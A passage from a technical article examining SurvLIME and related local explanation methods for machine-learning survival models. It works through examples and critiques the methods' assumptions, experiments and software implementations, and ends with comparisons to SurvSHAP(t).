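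This conversion is exact for the black box's own curve, but it is right for the Cox curve only where the two curves already agree. The weight also becomes very large where H is close to 1, because ln H is then close to zero. The squared weight is about 0.5 when H is 0.5, but 73 when H is 0.9 and about 9,700 when H is 0.99. A period in which predicted survival is near 37 percent can therefore determine the explanation almost alone. A weight of H would have avoided this, since the gap between two nearby cumulative hazards is roughly H times the gap between their logarithms.

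### An example with three neighbours

The four invented cancer patients from the first section have a Nelson-Aalen cumulative hazard of 0.25 from month 14 and 0.75 from month 37. If follow-up ends at month 60, both periods last 23 months, so they have equal weight. Suppose a black box predicts relapse from the number of positive nodes, and a doctor wants to understand its prediction for a patient with five. The covariate x is the number of positive nodes minus four, the average among the four training patients.

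| Nodes | x | Weight | H, months 14–37 | H, months 37–60 | Log ratios to baseline | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 5 (the patient) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.470 and 0.182 | 0.326 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.875 and 0.470 | 0.673 |

Without the correcting weights, the coefficient is

b = (1 × 1 × 0.326 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.673) / (1 × 1² + 0.5 × 2²) = 0.333,

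which is a hazard ratio of 1.40 per node. The neighbour with four nodes drops out because its x is zero.

The local Cox model gives the patient relapse-free probabilities of 71 percent in the first period and 35 percent in the second, while the black box gives 67 and 41 percent. The curves differ because the black box's predicted cumulative hazard for the patient is 1.6 times the baseline in the first period and 1.2 times in the second, and the Cox model has only one coefficient to fit both.

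With the correcting weights, the coefficient falls to 0.215 and the hazard ratio to 1.24. The second period has nearly all the influence because its cumulative hazards, 0.90 and 1.20, are close to 1. That period alone would give a coefficient of 0.211.

The result also depends on where the covariate's zero point is. If x is the number of nodes (4, 5 and 6), the basic objective gives a coefficient of 0.072 and a hazard ratio of 1.07 instead of 1.40, with the same black box, neighbours and baseline. In an ordinary Cox model fitted to patient data, the baseline hazard adjusts to such a shift. SurvLIME fixes the baseline beforehand and has no intercept, so with raw counts its local model must assign the baseline curve to a patient with zero nodes. Centring the covariates, as in the table, puts that reference point near an average training patient, whom the Nelson-Aalen baseline describes much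 better.

### Reading the coefficients

The coefficients have the same meaning as in an ordinary Cox model, except that they describe the black box's predictions, and only for patients similar to this one.

Kovalev and colleagues rank covariates by the size of their coefficients, but that size depends on each covariate's unit. Multiplying the coefficient by the patient's value for that covariate removes this dependence. The products add up to b·x, the local model's estimate of the patient's log ratio to the baseline, so each one is a covariate's contribution to that estimate. Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend ranking unstandardised covariates by the absolute value of the product in *SurvLIMEpy*, their paper on a Python package for the method.

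If the covariates are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, they recommend ranking by the coefficients. This ranking can still differ from the ranking by the products of coefficient and covariate value. Suppose albumin has a coefficient of −0.8 and the patient's value is 0.1 standard deviations above average, while age has a coefficient of 0.3 and the patient is 2 standard deviations older than average. The black box is more sensitive to albumin near this patient, but age contributes 0.6 to the log-risk score and albumin only −0.08. A doctor needs the products to explain why this patient's outlook is poor, but the coefficients are more useful for finding which change in the record would move the prediction most.

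### The original experiments

Kovalev and colleagues first tested SurvLIME on synthetic data. They generated two overlapping clusters of 1,000 points each, with five covariates per point, and drew event times from a different Cox model for each cluster. Two of the five coefficients were 0.1 or 0.15 in size, and the other three were practically zero. They then trained the two models to be explained, a Cox model and a random survival forest with 250 trees, on 900 points per cluster. For each of 100 test points per cluster, SurvLIME drew 1,000 neighbours within a distance of 0.5.

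When the black box was a Cox model, the researchers could compare SurvLIME's coefficients with the fitted model's and with those used to generate the data.

| Training data | Test data | Error against the fitted Cox model | Error against the generating coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Cluster 2 | Cluster 2 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Both | Cluster 1 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
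| Both | Cluster 2 | 0.014 | 0.065 |

In the last two rows, a single Cox model trained on both clusters fits neither well, and SurvLIME reproduced that model's coefficients, not the ones used to generate the data. An explanation should match the model it explains, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the model is right.

It is unclear how small these errors are. The printed formula takes the square root of the average distance between the two sets of coefficients, so an error of 0.038 would mean an average distance of only 0.0014. If the formula is a misprint for the usual root mean squared error, the typical distance is 0.038, about a fifth of the length of the generating coefficient vector (0.18).

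Recovering a Cox model's coefficients is the easiest test for a local Cox model. The surrogate and the black box have the same form, so the same coefficients are correct for every patient at every time, and the size of the neighbourhood hardly matters. In their review, Langbein and colleagues object that such tests mainly show that the optimization works. They also point out that all the simulated data came from Cox models and that the SurvLIME paper does not compare the method with any other explanation method.

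The forest has no coefficients to compare with, so the researchers checked only whether the local Cox model's curve was close to the forest's curve for the same patient, and they judged the match to be perfect. But this check can't detect wrong coefficients, because very different coefficients can give a patient the same curve, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.1. A stricter check would have compared the two models' curves for new neighbours of that patient, where wrong coefficients would give wrong predictions.

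When the researchers trained forests on only 10 to 40 points, the curves remained fairly close, but the coefficients were different for every training set, which is a warning sign. They attributed this to the forest's own predictions, which change a lot with so little data. This is plausible, but without known coefficients the experiment can't show whether the instability came from the forest or the explanation.

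The researchers also tested SurvLIME on six clinical datasets of 137 to 507 patients, covering leukaemia, lung cancer, a liver disease and heart transplants. SurvLIME's coefficients again matched those of the fitted Cox models. For the forests, the survival curves were close in many cases, so the paper concludes that "SurvLIME provides correct results". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a Cox model can usually imitate one forest curve at a time.

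### SurvLIME-Inf and SurvLIME-KS

The same group published two variants within months. *SurvLIME-Inf* (Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov, 2020) replaces the squared differences with the largest difference at any time. Only the highest and lowest log ratios for each neighbour then matter, and the coefficients have to bring b·x close to their midpoint. The task becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The variant does not use the H/ln H weights. In the example with three neighbours, it allows any coefficient between 0.326 and 0.336, a range that includes the 0.333 from the basic objective.

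Utkin and colleagues compared the two methods on Cox models trained on very few synthetic patients. The errors are distances from the fitted Cox model's coefficients.

| Training patients | SurvLIME | SurvLIME-Inf |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.290 |
| 20 | 0.659 | 0.358 |
| 30 | 0.347 | 0.398 |
| 40 | 0.324 | 0.388 |

SurvLIME-Inf did better with 10 or 20 patients and worse with 30 or 40. Few people would train a black box on 20 patients, so this advantage matters little in practice. Pachón-García and colleagues found that the speed gain was also negligible in their software.

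SurvLIME-KS is for black boxes whose predictions are unreliable because of small samples or outliers. Kovalev and Utkin (2020), in *A robust algorithm for explaining unreliable machine learning survival models*, put a band around each predicted curve and choose the coefficients that do best if the true curve is the least favourable one within the band. They also penalize large coefficients. To build the band, they rescale the cumulative hazard to run from 0 to 1, like a cumulative probability, apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bounds, a standard confidence band for such curves, and convert the result back. They concede that these are not true Kolmogorov-Smirnov bounds, and they treat the confidence level as a setting to adjust. The printed formula cuts the band off at 1, although a cumulative hazard can exceed 1.

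The bands made the explanations of Cox models worse and those of forests better. With 20 synthetic training patients, the average distance between the local Cox model's curve and the black box's curve rose from 0.076 to 0.102 when the black box was a Cox model and fell from 0.095 to 0.073 when it was a forest. On the Veteran data, from a trial of 137 men with lung cancer, the distance rose from 0.052 to 0.076 for the Cox model and fell from 0.074 to 0.057 for the forest.

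In another test, the researchers replaced a quarter of 500 training patients with outliers. For the forest, the bands reduced the distance from 0.426 to 0.080. But the bands reduced it almost as much without outliers, from 0.413 to 0.076. The improvement therefore seems to have little to do with outliers and more to do with how poorly the version without bands matched a forest trained on a large sample.

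### Choices in the software

The SurvLIME algorithm doesn't specify how to draw or weight the neighbours. Kovalev and colleagues, in their synthetic experiments, drew them uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 and used the weight 1 − √(distance/radius). With five covariates, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so half the neighbours had a weight below 0.07. A radius of 0.5 is small for synthetic covariates that range from −8 to 8. For clinical covariates in their original units, the same radius would cover a difference of half a year in age, or half the distance from non-smoker to smoker.

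SurvLIMEpy and the R package that Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) describe in *survex* fill these gaps differently.

| Choice | SurvLIMEpy | survex |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Normal distribution around the patient | Normal distribution around the patient |
| Weights | Density of the same normal distribution | Exponential kernel, as in the LIME software |
| Default width for p covariates and n patients | (4/(n(p+2)))^(1/(p+4)) | 0.75 × √p |
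| Baseline | Nelson-Aalen on the training data, unless the user supplies another | Estimated on the generated neighbours |
| Default output | Coefficients | Coefficient times value |

With four covariates and about 150 training patients, the default kernel width is 0.5 in SurvLIMEpy and 1.5 in survex. SurvLIMEpy also uses this width as the spread of the neighbours, measured in standard deviations of each covariate. The width shrinks as the training set grows, so the explanation becomes more local. survex offers the SurvLIMEpy width as an option, but its default width depends only on the number of covariates.

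Langbein and colleagues write in their review that both packages estimate the baseline with the Breslow estimator, but Pachón-García and colleagues give Nelson-Aalen as their default. The choice matters because SurvLIME has no intercept to correct a baseline that is too high or too low.

SurvLIMEpy uses squared log differences by default, but users can choose another distance, including the one from SurvLIME-Inf. It can also repeat the explanation with new random neighbours, ten times by default, and average the coefficients. Models such as DeepHit may predict at fewer time points than SurvLIME needs, so SurvLIMEpy interpolates between their predictions.

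Pachón-García and colleagues tested the package on three of the six clinical datasets, with standardised continuous covariates and 100 repetitions per patient. One dataset came from a trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis and had 169 usable patients. The table compares the fitted Cox model's coefficients with SurvLIME's median coefficients over the 17 test patients.

| Covariate | Fitted Cox model | SurvLIME |
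|---|---|---|
| Mayo risk score | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| Bilirubin | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Treatment | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| Disease stage | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The researchers describe the two columns as close. The covariates are in the same order, but the three largest coefficients are more than a third too small. For a one standard deviation increase in the risk score, the hazard ratio is 11.5 in the Cox model and 5.0 in SurvLIME. In the lung cancer data from the North Central Cancer Treatment Group, all seven coefficients were only about 8 percent too small. Even in this test, which is the easiest, the coefficients are a better guide to direction and order than to size.

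The negative coefficient for bilirubin looks wrong, because the event was more common in patients with high bilirubin. Pachón-García and colleagues suspect that the Cox model's coefficient is negative because bilirubin has a correlation of 0.69 with the risk score. SurvLIME also gave bilirubin a negative coefficient, as it should if it explains the model faithfully.

SurvLIME also explained a DeepSurv network trained on the first synthetic cluster. Its median coefficients were 0.07 and −0.13 for the two covariates that mattered (the true coefficients were 0.1 and −0.15), and within 0.01 of zero for the other three. This is a somewhat harder test, because the network could have learned something other than a weighted sum. But the data came from a Cox model, so there were no interactions or time-dependent effects to learn.

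## When a local Cox model misdescribes the black box

Survival forests and neural networks can predict effects that reverse over time or jump at a cut-off. Most tests of SurvLIME use simulated Cox data, which has no such effects. SurvLIME still returns one coefficient per covariate when they occur, and the coefficients don't show whether the fit is good. Some of the failures below come from the Cox model itself. Those that come from SurvLIME's formula or from how software draws the artificial neighbours are easier to fix.

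### Effects that reverse during follow-up

Suppose a forest predicts that a treatment helps at first and harms later. Follow-up has two periods of equal length, and the prediction for untreated patients equals SurvLIME's baseline.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard, untreated | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cumulative hazard, treated | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Log of the ratio | −0.69 | +0.69 |
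| Survival, untreated | 82% | 67% |
| Survival, treated | 90% | 45% |

The basic version of SurvLIME uses only the time average of the log ratio. That average is zero here, so the treatment gets a coefficient of zero, and a doctor would conclude that the forest does not use it. If the second period were twice as long, the coefficient would be 0.23 and the hazard ratio 1.26, even though the forest's predictions within each period would be the same.

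The full version, which adds the correcting weights H/ln H, also fails to show the early benefit. The squared weights are 0.002 in the first period and 12.9 in the second, so the coefficient becomes 0.69 and the treatment seems to double the hazard throughout.

Kovalev and colleagues see the Cox model's time-independence as convenient because it simplifies the optimization. Krzyziński and colleagues reply that it prevents SurvLIME from properly explaining covariates whose effects change over time. Pachón-García and colleagues want to add time-varying importance to their Python package, SurvLIMEpy, but expect it to require significantly more computation.

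A crude remedy is to fit each period separately, which gives coefficients of −0.69 and +0.69 in the example. But the second coefficient still describes the harm accumulated since the start. In the second period alone, cumulative hazard grows by 0.7 for treated patients and 0.2 for untreated patients, so the treated patients' hazard is 3.5 times as high.

Comparing survival curves can also reveal the problem. By default, the R package survex plots the black box's curve and the local Cox model's curve for the patient in one graph (*R/plot_surv_lime.R*). A large gap between them is a warning, but it doesn't show which covariate is responsible.

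### The missing intercept

SurvLIME's objective has no intercept, the constant term that lets a regression line cross the vertical axis anywhere. SurvLIME can therefore give a covariate a nonzero coefficient even if the black box does not use it. This follows from the algebra of the published objective.

Suppose a black box's prediction doesn't depend on a covariate anywhere near a patient whose value is 4. The patient is at high risk for other reasons, and the average log ratio to the baseline is 0.8 for the patient and all neighbours. With equally weighted neighbours at 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the basic objective gives

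b = 0.8 × (3.5 + 4 + 4.5) / (3.5² + 4² + 4.5²) = 9.6 / 48.5 ≈ 0.20.

According to the explanation, each extra unit then raises the hazard by about 22 percent, although the black box's prediction would not change. A regression with an intercept would give a constant of 0.8 and a coefficient of zero. Without an intercept, the regression can reach 0.8 only through the coefficient, so the product of the coefficient and the feature's value, 0.20 × 4, accounts for all of the patient's excess risk.

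With several covariates, the level is divided among them. If the prediction is flat and there are many neighbours, each covariate's share is proportional to the square of the ratio between its value and its standard deviation among the neighbours. For a 70-year-old with five positive lymph nodes, and neighbours with standard deviations of 10 years and 5 nodes, age gets 0.77 of the 0.8 and nodes get 0.02. Neither affects the prediction, and age gets more only because 70 is seven times its standard deviation, while the node count equals its own.

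Neither SurvLIMEpy nor survex removes the problem. SurvLIMEpy uses each covariate's standard deviation to draw and weight neighbours, but fits the coefficients to the values the user supplies. Pachón-García and colleagues standardised the continuous covariates before training their models, and the example in *A python package implementing SurvLIME algorithm* on PyPI also has a separate preprocessing step. The survex code, *R/surv_lime.R*, standardises covariates to calculate distances, but fits the coefficients to the original values. survex estimates the baseline from the observed event times, not from the generated neighbours as in the earlier comparison of the packages.

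Standardising the covariates first helps for patients close to the average. If a patient's standardised value is 0 and the neighbours are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the coefficient in the example is correctly zero. But if the value is 2 and the neighbours are at 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the coefficient is 0.38. The error is largest for unusual patients, whose predictions doctors may most want to understand.

The best remedy is to add an intercept. SurvLIMEpy users can get a similar result by subtracting the patient's value from every covariate and supplying the patient's predicted cumulative hazard as the baseline. The log ratio is then zero for the patient, and the coefficients describe only how the prediction changes nearby.

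The missing intercept can matter even if the black box is a Cox model, because the coefficients have to absorb any difference between the black box's baseline and SurvLIME's. Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov (2023) note in *SurvBeX* that SurvLIME does especially well when both models calculate the baseline in the same way. In Pachón-García and colleagues' test on the Veteran lung cancer data, the fitted Cox model had a coefficient of −0.74 for the Karnofsky score, a measure of how well patients can look after themselves, while SurvLIME's median coefficient was −0.53. The missing intercept may explain part of this gap, but the researchers did not test this.

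### Weights that favour one part of the curve

H/ln H grows without limit as the cumulative hazard H nears 1, so the period when predicted survival is close to 37 percent can dominate the explanation. When H is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

The survex code avoids this by adding 1.0001 to every cumulative hazard before taking logarithms, but this moves the problem to the start of follow-up. The squared weight is about 10,000 at a cumulative hazard of 0.01, 133 at 0.1 and 8 at 1. The addition also shrinks the log ratios. Suppose a black box predicts a constant hazard ratio of 2 for a treatment, and the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.01 in one period and 0.4 in another of equal length.

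| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard, untreated | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Cumulative hazard, treated | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| True log ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log ratio after adding 1.0001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Squared weight | 2,600 | 9 |

The early period dominates, and its log ratio is now close to zero. The coefficient is 0.011, which is a hazard ratio of 1.01 instead of 2. This code dates from October 2023, but ModelOriented's *Helper functions for predict_parts.R* lists the same default of 1.0001 for a version with more options.

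The code has two further faults. It multiplies a table of neighbours and times by the interval lengths along the wrong axis, so many intervals get another interval's length. It also lets the user set a maximum number of iterations but never passes it to the optimizer, which may stop before it reaches the best coefficients. The objective is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem, so standard linear algebra could solve it exactly.

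Omitting the correcting weights, or using H alone as the weight, avoids both extremes. Users who keep H/ln H should check whether the coefficients change much when they exclude times when H is close to 1.

### Steps in a forest's predictions

A forest's prediction changes only when a covariate crosses a cut-off in one of the trees, so a small neighbourhood may contain no change to explain. Suppose a patient is 64 and the forest's log cumulative hazard jumps by 0.6 at age 65. Even with an intercept and evenly spread neighbours, the local Cox model's hazard ratio per year of age depends on how wide the neighbourhood is.

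| Neighbours' ages | Coefficient per year | Hazard ratio per year |
|---|---|---|
| Within half a year | 0 | 1.00 |
| Within 2 years | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| Within 10 years | 0.04 | 1.05 |

All three correctly summarise the same step over different ranges, so the reader needs to know the width of the neighbourhood to interpret a coefficient. A real forest has many smaller steps, which makes the problem less severe for continuous covariates. A plot of the forest's prediction against age would show the steps directly.

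Yes-or-no covariates are harder for SurvLIMEpy, because it draws their values from a normal distribution too. Suppose half the patients received a treatment, and the forest predicts that it halves the cumulative hazard. With four covariates and about 150 training patients, the default setting draws treatment values for a treated patient's neighbours from around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The trees separate treated from untreated patients at 0.5, so only about 2 percent of the neighbours count as untreated. These are also far from the patient, so they carry only about 0.2 percent of the total weight. Even with an intercept, the treatment coefficient would be about −0.03, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.97 instead of 0.50.

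In survex, users can avoid this by declaring the covariate categorical, so that the package draws the covariate's values from those in the data. With either package, it is simpler to switch the treatment in the patient's record and compare the two predicted curves.

### Unstable explanations

SurvLIME's coefficients also vary because it draws neighbours at random. In Kovalev and colleagues' experiment with forests trained on 10 to 40 patients, the coefficients were very unstable, but the forest changed along with the training data. Isolating the effect of the neighbours requires keeping the black box fixed and drawing new neighbours.

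Pachón-García and colleagues did this 100 times per test patient, with Cox models trained on synthetic data. The average coefficients were close to the true ones and varied little between patients. In the worst of the 100 runs for each patient, the coefficients varied much more, especially in one of the two datasets. Averaging many runs reduces this variation, but it can't correct a bias present in every run, such as the one from the missing intercept.

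The explanation also depends on software defaults. SurvLIMEpy draws 1,000 neighbours by default, while survex draws 100. According to R Observatory, survex 1.2.0 changed the default kernel width, which controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. With four covariates, the width fell from 1.73 to 1.5. A software update can therefore change the explanation for the same patient and model.

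### The ranking test against SurvSHAP(t)

Krzyziński and colleagues compared SurvLIME with SurvSHAP(t), their own method for dividing a predicted survival curve among the covariates. They followed the design of the original SurvLIME experiments, using one synthetic dataset for each of the two clusters. They fitted a Cox model to 90% of each dataset and explained its predictions for the remaining 10%.

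For each test patient, the correct ranking ordered the covariates by the absolute value of the fitted Cox model's coefficient times the patient's value. The researchers compared each method's ranking with this one using a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset centred at zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
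| Dataset centred away from zero | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t) did better on both datasets. The researchers were testing their own method, but the definition of the correct order should have favoured SurvLIME, whose explanation also consists of Cox coefficients. One weakness of the test is that three of the five covariates had practically no effect when the data were generated, so their order in the fitted model is mostly chance.

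The missing intercept may have contributed to SurvLIME's low score on the second dataset. An average patient there has a log-risk score of 1.0 under the generating model, but SurvLIME's baseline describes roughly an average patient. An intercept could absorb the difference, but without one, SurvLIME has to change the coefficients. This can't be the whole explanation, because SurvSHAP(t) also did worse on that dataset.

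The researchers then explained random survival forests trained on the same data. A forest has no coefficients to give the correct order of covariates, so they used permutation importance instead. On the dataset centred at zero, SurvLIME's rankings for 100 patients were close to random, and each covariate appeared about equally often in almost every place. In SurvSHAP(t)'s rankings, one covariate was clearly the most common in first place and another in second. A global ranking doesn't have to hold for every patient, but a covariate with almost no effect should rarely come first.

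Two of the failures described above would together produce this pattern. If the forest's prediction is nearly flat around a patient, SurvLIME without an intercept ranks the covariates by the size of the patient's values. All five covariates have the same distribution in this dataset, so each would rank first about equally often. A nearly flat prediction is plausible if the neighbourhoods were as small as those in the original experiments. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

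A study of 299 heart failure patients produced a result that is also consistent with this. When SurvLIME explained a Cox model, it most often ranked blood sodium first, although sodium was only sixth of eight covariates by permutation importance. Sodium is usually around 140 millimoles per litre and varies by only a few percent between patients, so it would be likely to absorb a patient's overall risk level if the covariates were not centred.

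### Surrogates that replace the Cox model

Other researchers have fitted a more flexible surrogate to address the Cox model's limits. Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov (2023), in *SurvBeNIM*, describe an earlier method called SurvNAM, which replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves, one per covariate. A small neural network learns each curve. SurvNAM can show that risk rises with age up to 70 and then levels off, but the reader has to study a plot instead of one hazard ratio. SurvNAM also still assumes proportional hazards, so it can't show that a treatment helps early and harms late.

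SurvBeX drops that assumption by using the Beran estimator, which predicts a patient's survival curve from the outcomes of training patients, weighted by their similarity to that patient. At each event time, the estimated survival probability falls by a fraction equal to the weight of the patient who had the event divided by the total weight of those still at risk. A coefficient for each covariate sets how much a difference in that covariate reduces similarity. SurvBeX chooses the coefficients that make the Beran curves match the black box's curves for the neighbours.

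For example, if the coefficient for positive nodes is zero, all four invented cancer patients count equally, and a new patient has a 75 percent chance of being relapse-free after month 14 and 38 percent after month 37. Suppose the new patient has five positive nodes and the coefficient is large enough to give patient A, who also has five, a weight of 0.59. C, D and B get 0.24, 0.12 and 0.05. Because A and D relapsed, the predicted probabilities fall to 41 and 12 percent.

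The formula squares the coefficients, so 2 and −2 give the same curve. A SurvBeX coefficient can show that node count matters for the prediction, but not whether more nodes raise or lower the risk. It also can't be converted into a hazard ratio. This is a serious limitation for a doctor who wants to know why a patient's outlook is poor.

In the SurvBeX paper's tests on synthetic data from a single Cox model, SurvLIME was more accurate when the black box was a Cox model, and SurvBeX was more accurate when it was a random survival forest. For the forest, the researchers judged the explanations' coefficients against those that had generated the data, which is a questionable standard because the forest may not have learned them correctly. SurvBeX also matched the forest's survival curves better, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

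SurvBeNIM replaces each fixed coefficient with a neural network, so a covariate's importance can depend on its value. Users can train these networks separately for each patient or, to make later explanations faster, once for all patients. However, the importance values don't add up to the prediction, and the surrogate itself now contains several neural networks.

| Surrogate | What it adds to SurvLIME | What the reader loses |
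|---|---|---|
| SurvNAM | Curved effects | A single hazard ratio per covariate |
| SurvBeX | Survival curves that can cross | Hazard ratios and the direction of effects |
| SurvBeNIM | Importance that depends on a covariate's value | Contributions that add up, and a surrogate simple enough to check by hand |

None of these methods keeps the simple table of hazard ratios that made the Cox model attractive as a surrogate.

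### Measuring fidelity and stability

Research on LIME has produced ways to measure these problems. In their 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues distinguish fidelity, locality (whether the neighbours represent the area around the case) and stability (whether small changes or repeated runs give a different explanation). They point out that users can't tell whether an explanation's instability comes from the explanation method or the black box.

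In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested these properties separately for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. In the first experiment, Burger trained a neural network on two-dimensional synthetic data and explained its predictions at 50 points where it gave a probability close to 50 percent, fitting a logistic surrogate to 3,000 neighbours of each point and checking it on 4,500 new ones.

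The surrogate was least accurate near the point it was supposed to explain. The mean squared difference between its probabilities and the network's was 0.109 in the innermost region and 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3 percent of the neighbours were in the innermost region, so they hardly affected the average. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 19 percentage points on average. Burger chose points near the decision boundary, where the network's predictions change quickly, so the error may be smaller elsewhere.

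Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant prediction using a skill score,

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error / constant prediction's error).

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the constant. The average was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 in the innermost region.

A second experiment tested whether the neighbours could exist in reality. Burger generated artificial records by adding normally distributed noise to five numerical features in US census data. About 73 percent of the records were impossible, mostly because a capital gain or loss was negative, and preserving the correlations between features didn't help. The share depends heavily on the features. With a different set of six features that left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampling produced impossible values in only 0.2 percent of records.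 Both SurvLIME packages add normal noise to numerical covariates, so for a patient with no positive lymph nodes, about half the neighbours would have a negative number of nodes.

In the third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people and changed only how the neighbours were drawn. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the top-ranked feature in 8 percent of cases, while shuffling the values of all features independently changed it in 20 percent. The surrogates' errors on real records were nearly the same with both methods, so high fidelity alone doesn't show that a ranking is reliable.

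### Checks for users

Most of the following checks require only that you can get the black box's predictions for new records. Check 4 also involves retraining it, and check 6 requires data to fit a Cox model.

1. **Test the fit on new neighbours.** Compare the survival curves of the black box and the surrogate for neighbours that SurvLIME did not use, reporting the closest ones separately. As a reference, use the patient's own predicted curve for every neighbour. If the surrogate does no better than this, its coefficients explain nothing about how the prediction changes.
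2. **Add a covariate that the black box never receives.** Give it values around 100 with a standard deviation of 1. Its coefficient times its value should be close to zero. A large product means that the missing intercept is distorting the explanation.
3. **Split the follow-up period.** Fit the coefficients separately to the early and late parts of the curves. If a coefficient changes sign, a single hazard ratio is misleading.
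4. **Redraw the neighbours and change their spread.** Keep the black box fixed, repeat the explanation at least ten times, then halve and double the width of the neighbourhood. Afterwards, retrain the black box on a resampled dataset to see how much instability comes from the model.
5. **Look at the artificial patients.** Check for negative counts, fractional treatments and impossible combinations, such as a patient with two tumour types that exclude each other.
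6. **Explain a Cox model first.** Fit one to the same data and run SurvLIME on it with the same settings. If SurvLIME can't recover coefficients that the user can look up, there is little reason to trust it on a forest.

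## Explanations that vary with follow-up time

If a treatment helps early and harms later, SurvLIME still gives it a single coefficient, which can be zero even when the treatment greatly changes the black box's predictions. Methods based on Shapley values avoid this problem by dividing the predicted survival probability among the covariates separately at each time point, and they need no Cox model as a surrogate.

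### Dividing one survival probability

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In a survival model, they divide the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the patient's covariates. The calculation starts from the average prediction, fixes the covariates one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. That change can depend on the order, so a covariate's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

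Suppose a black box predicts the probability of being relapse-free at 24 months from two facts about a patient.

| | Small tumour | Large tumour |
|---|---|---|
| No positive nodes | 90% | 80% |
| Positive nodes | 70% | 40% |

A quarter of the reference patients are in each cell, so the average prediction is 70 percent. A patient with positive nodes and a large tumour has a prediction of 40 percent, which leaves a difference of −30 points to divide between the two features. With only the nodes fixed, the expected prediction is the average of 70 and 40, or 55 percent. With only the tumour size fixed, it is the average of 80 and 40, or 60 percent.

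| Order | Contribution of nodes | Contribution of tumour size |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes first | 55 − 70 = −15 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| Tumour size first | 40 − 60 = −20 | 60 − 70 = −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to −30 percentage points, and they depend on the choice of reference patients. If all the reference patients had positive nodes, the average prediction would be 55 percent, the nodes would contribute nothing and tumour size would contribute −15 points. The Cox model's log-risk score also depends on the choice of reference patient.

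### SurvSHAP(t)

SurvSHAP(t), the method of Krzyziński and colleagues, repeats this calculation at every time point. For each covariate it produces a curve φ(t), and at any time t the curves satisfy

S(t) = average predicted survival at t + φ₁(t) + … + φₚ(t).

In the earlier example, where SurvLIME gave a treatment a coefficient of zero, predicted survival in the first period was 90 percent with treatment and 82 percent without it. In the second period, it was 45 percent with treatment and 67 percent without it. If half the reference patients received the treatment, it contributes +4 percentage points to a treated patient's predicted survival in the first period and −11 in the second. These contributions show both the reversal and its size in terms of survival.

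SurvSHAP(t) ranks covariates by the area between each curve and zero, ignoring sign. The treatment in the example averages about 8 points by this measure, so it would rank as important, but this single number again does not show that the effect reverses.

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of covariates, which means 256 subsets for eight covariates and more than a billion for 30. For each subset, the model makes a prediction for every reference patient, with the patient's own values substituted for the covariates in the subset. Each prediction is a whole curve, so the same model runs can be used for all time points. With many covariates, the software either samples some of the possible orderings of the covariates or fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions for different subsets (KernelSHAP).

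### A covariate whose effect reverses

The main synthetic experiment had 1,000 patients and five covariates. The covariate x₁ was a yes-or-no variable with a log hazard ratio of −0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln(t). Patients with x₁ = 1 therefore had about half the hazard of the others at time 1, the same hazard at about time 2.1 and nearly nine times the hazard at time 10. Three other covariates had constant effects, and x₅ was practically noise.

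Krzyziński and colleagues fitted a random survival forest and a Cox model to these data. The forest had an integrated Brier score of 0.097 and the Cox model 0.167. Overfitting may explain part of this gap, because the paper describes no separate test patients for this experiment. For their example patient, the forest's SurvSHAP(t) curve for x₁ was positive at first and negative later, while the Cox model's curve did not change sign.

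To check this for all patients, the researchers calculated the share of patients for whom a covariate's contribution changed sign, meaning it was positive for more than 5 percent of the period and negative for more than 5 percent.

| Covariate | True effect on the log-hazard | Forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (yes or no) | Reverses | 0.954 | 0.000 |
| x₂ (yes or no) | Constant | 0.127 | 0.000 |
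| x₃ (continuous) | Constant | 0.154 | 0.072 |
| x₄ (continuous) | Constant | 0.274 | 0.066 |
| x₅ (continuous) | Practically none | 0.481 | 0.015 |

The measure correctly identifies x₁ in the forest. But the noise covariate changes sign for nearly half the patients, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the other values as low. This is probably because its contributions stay close to zero, where small fluctuations in the forest's predictions can change the sign. Anyone who searches real data for sign changes will therefore find false reversals, and should check that the contribution is large on both sides of zero.

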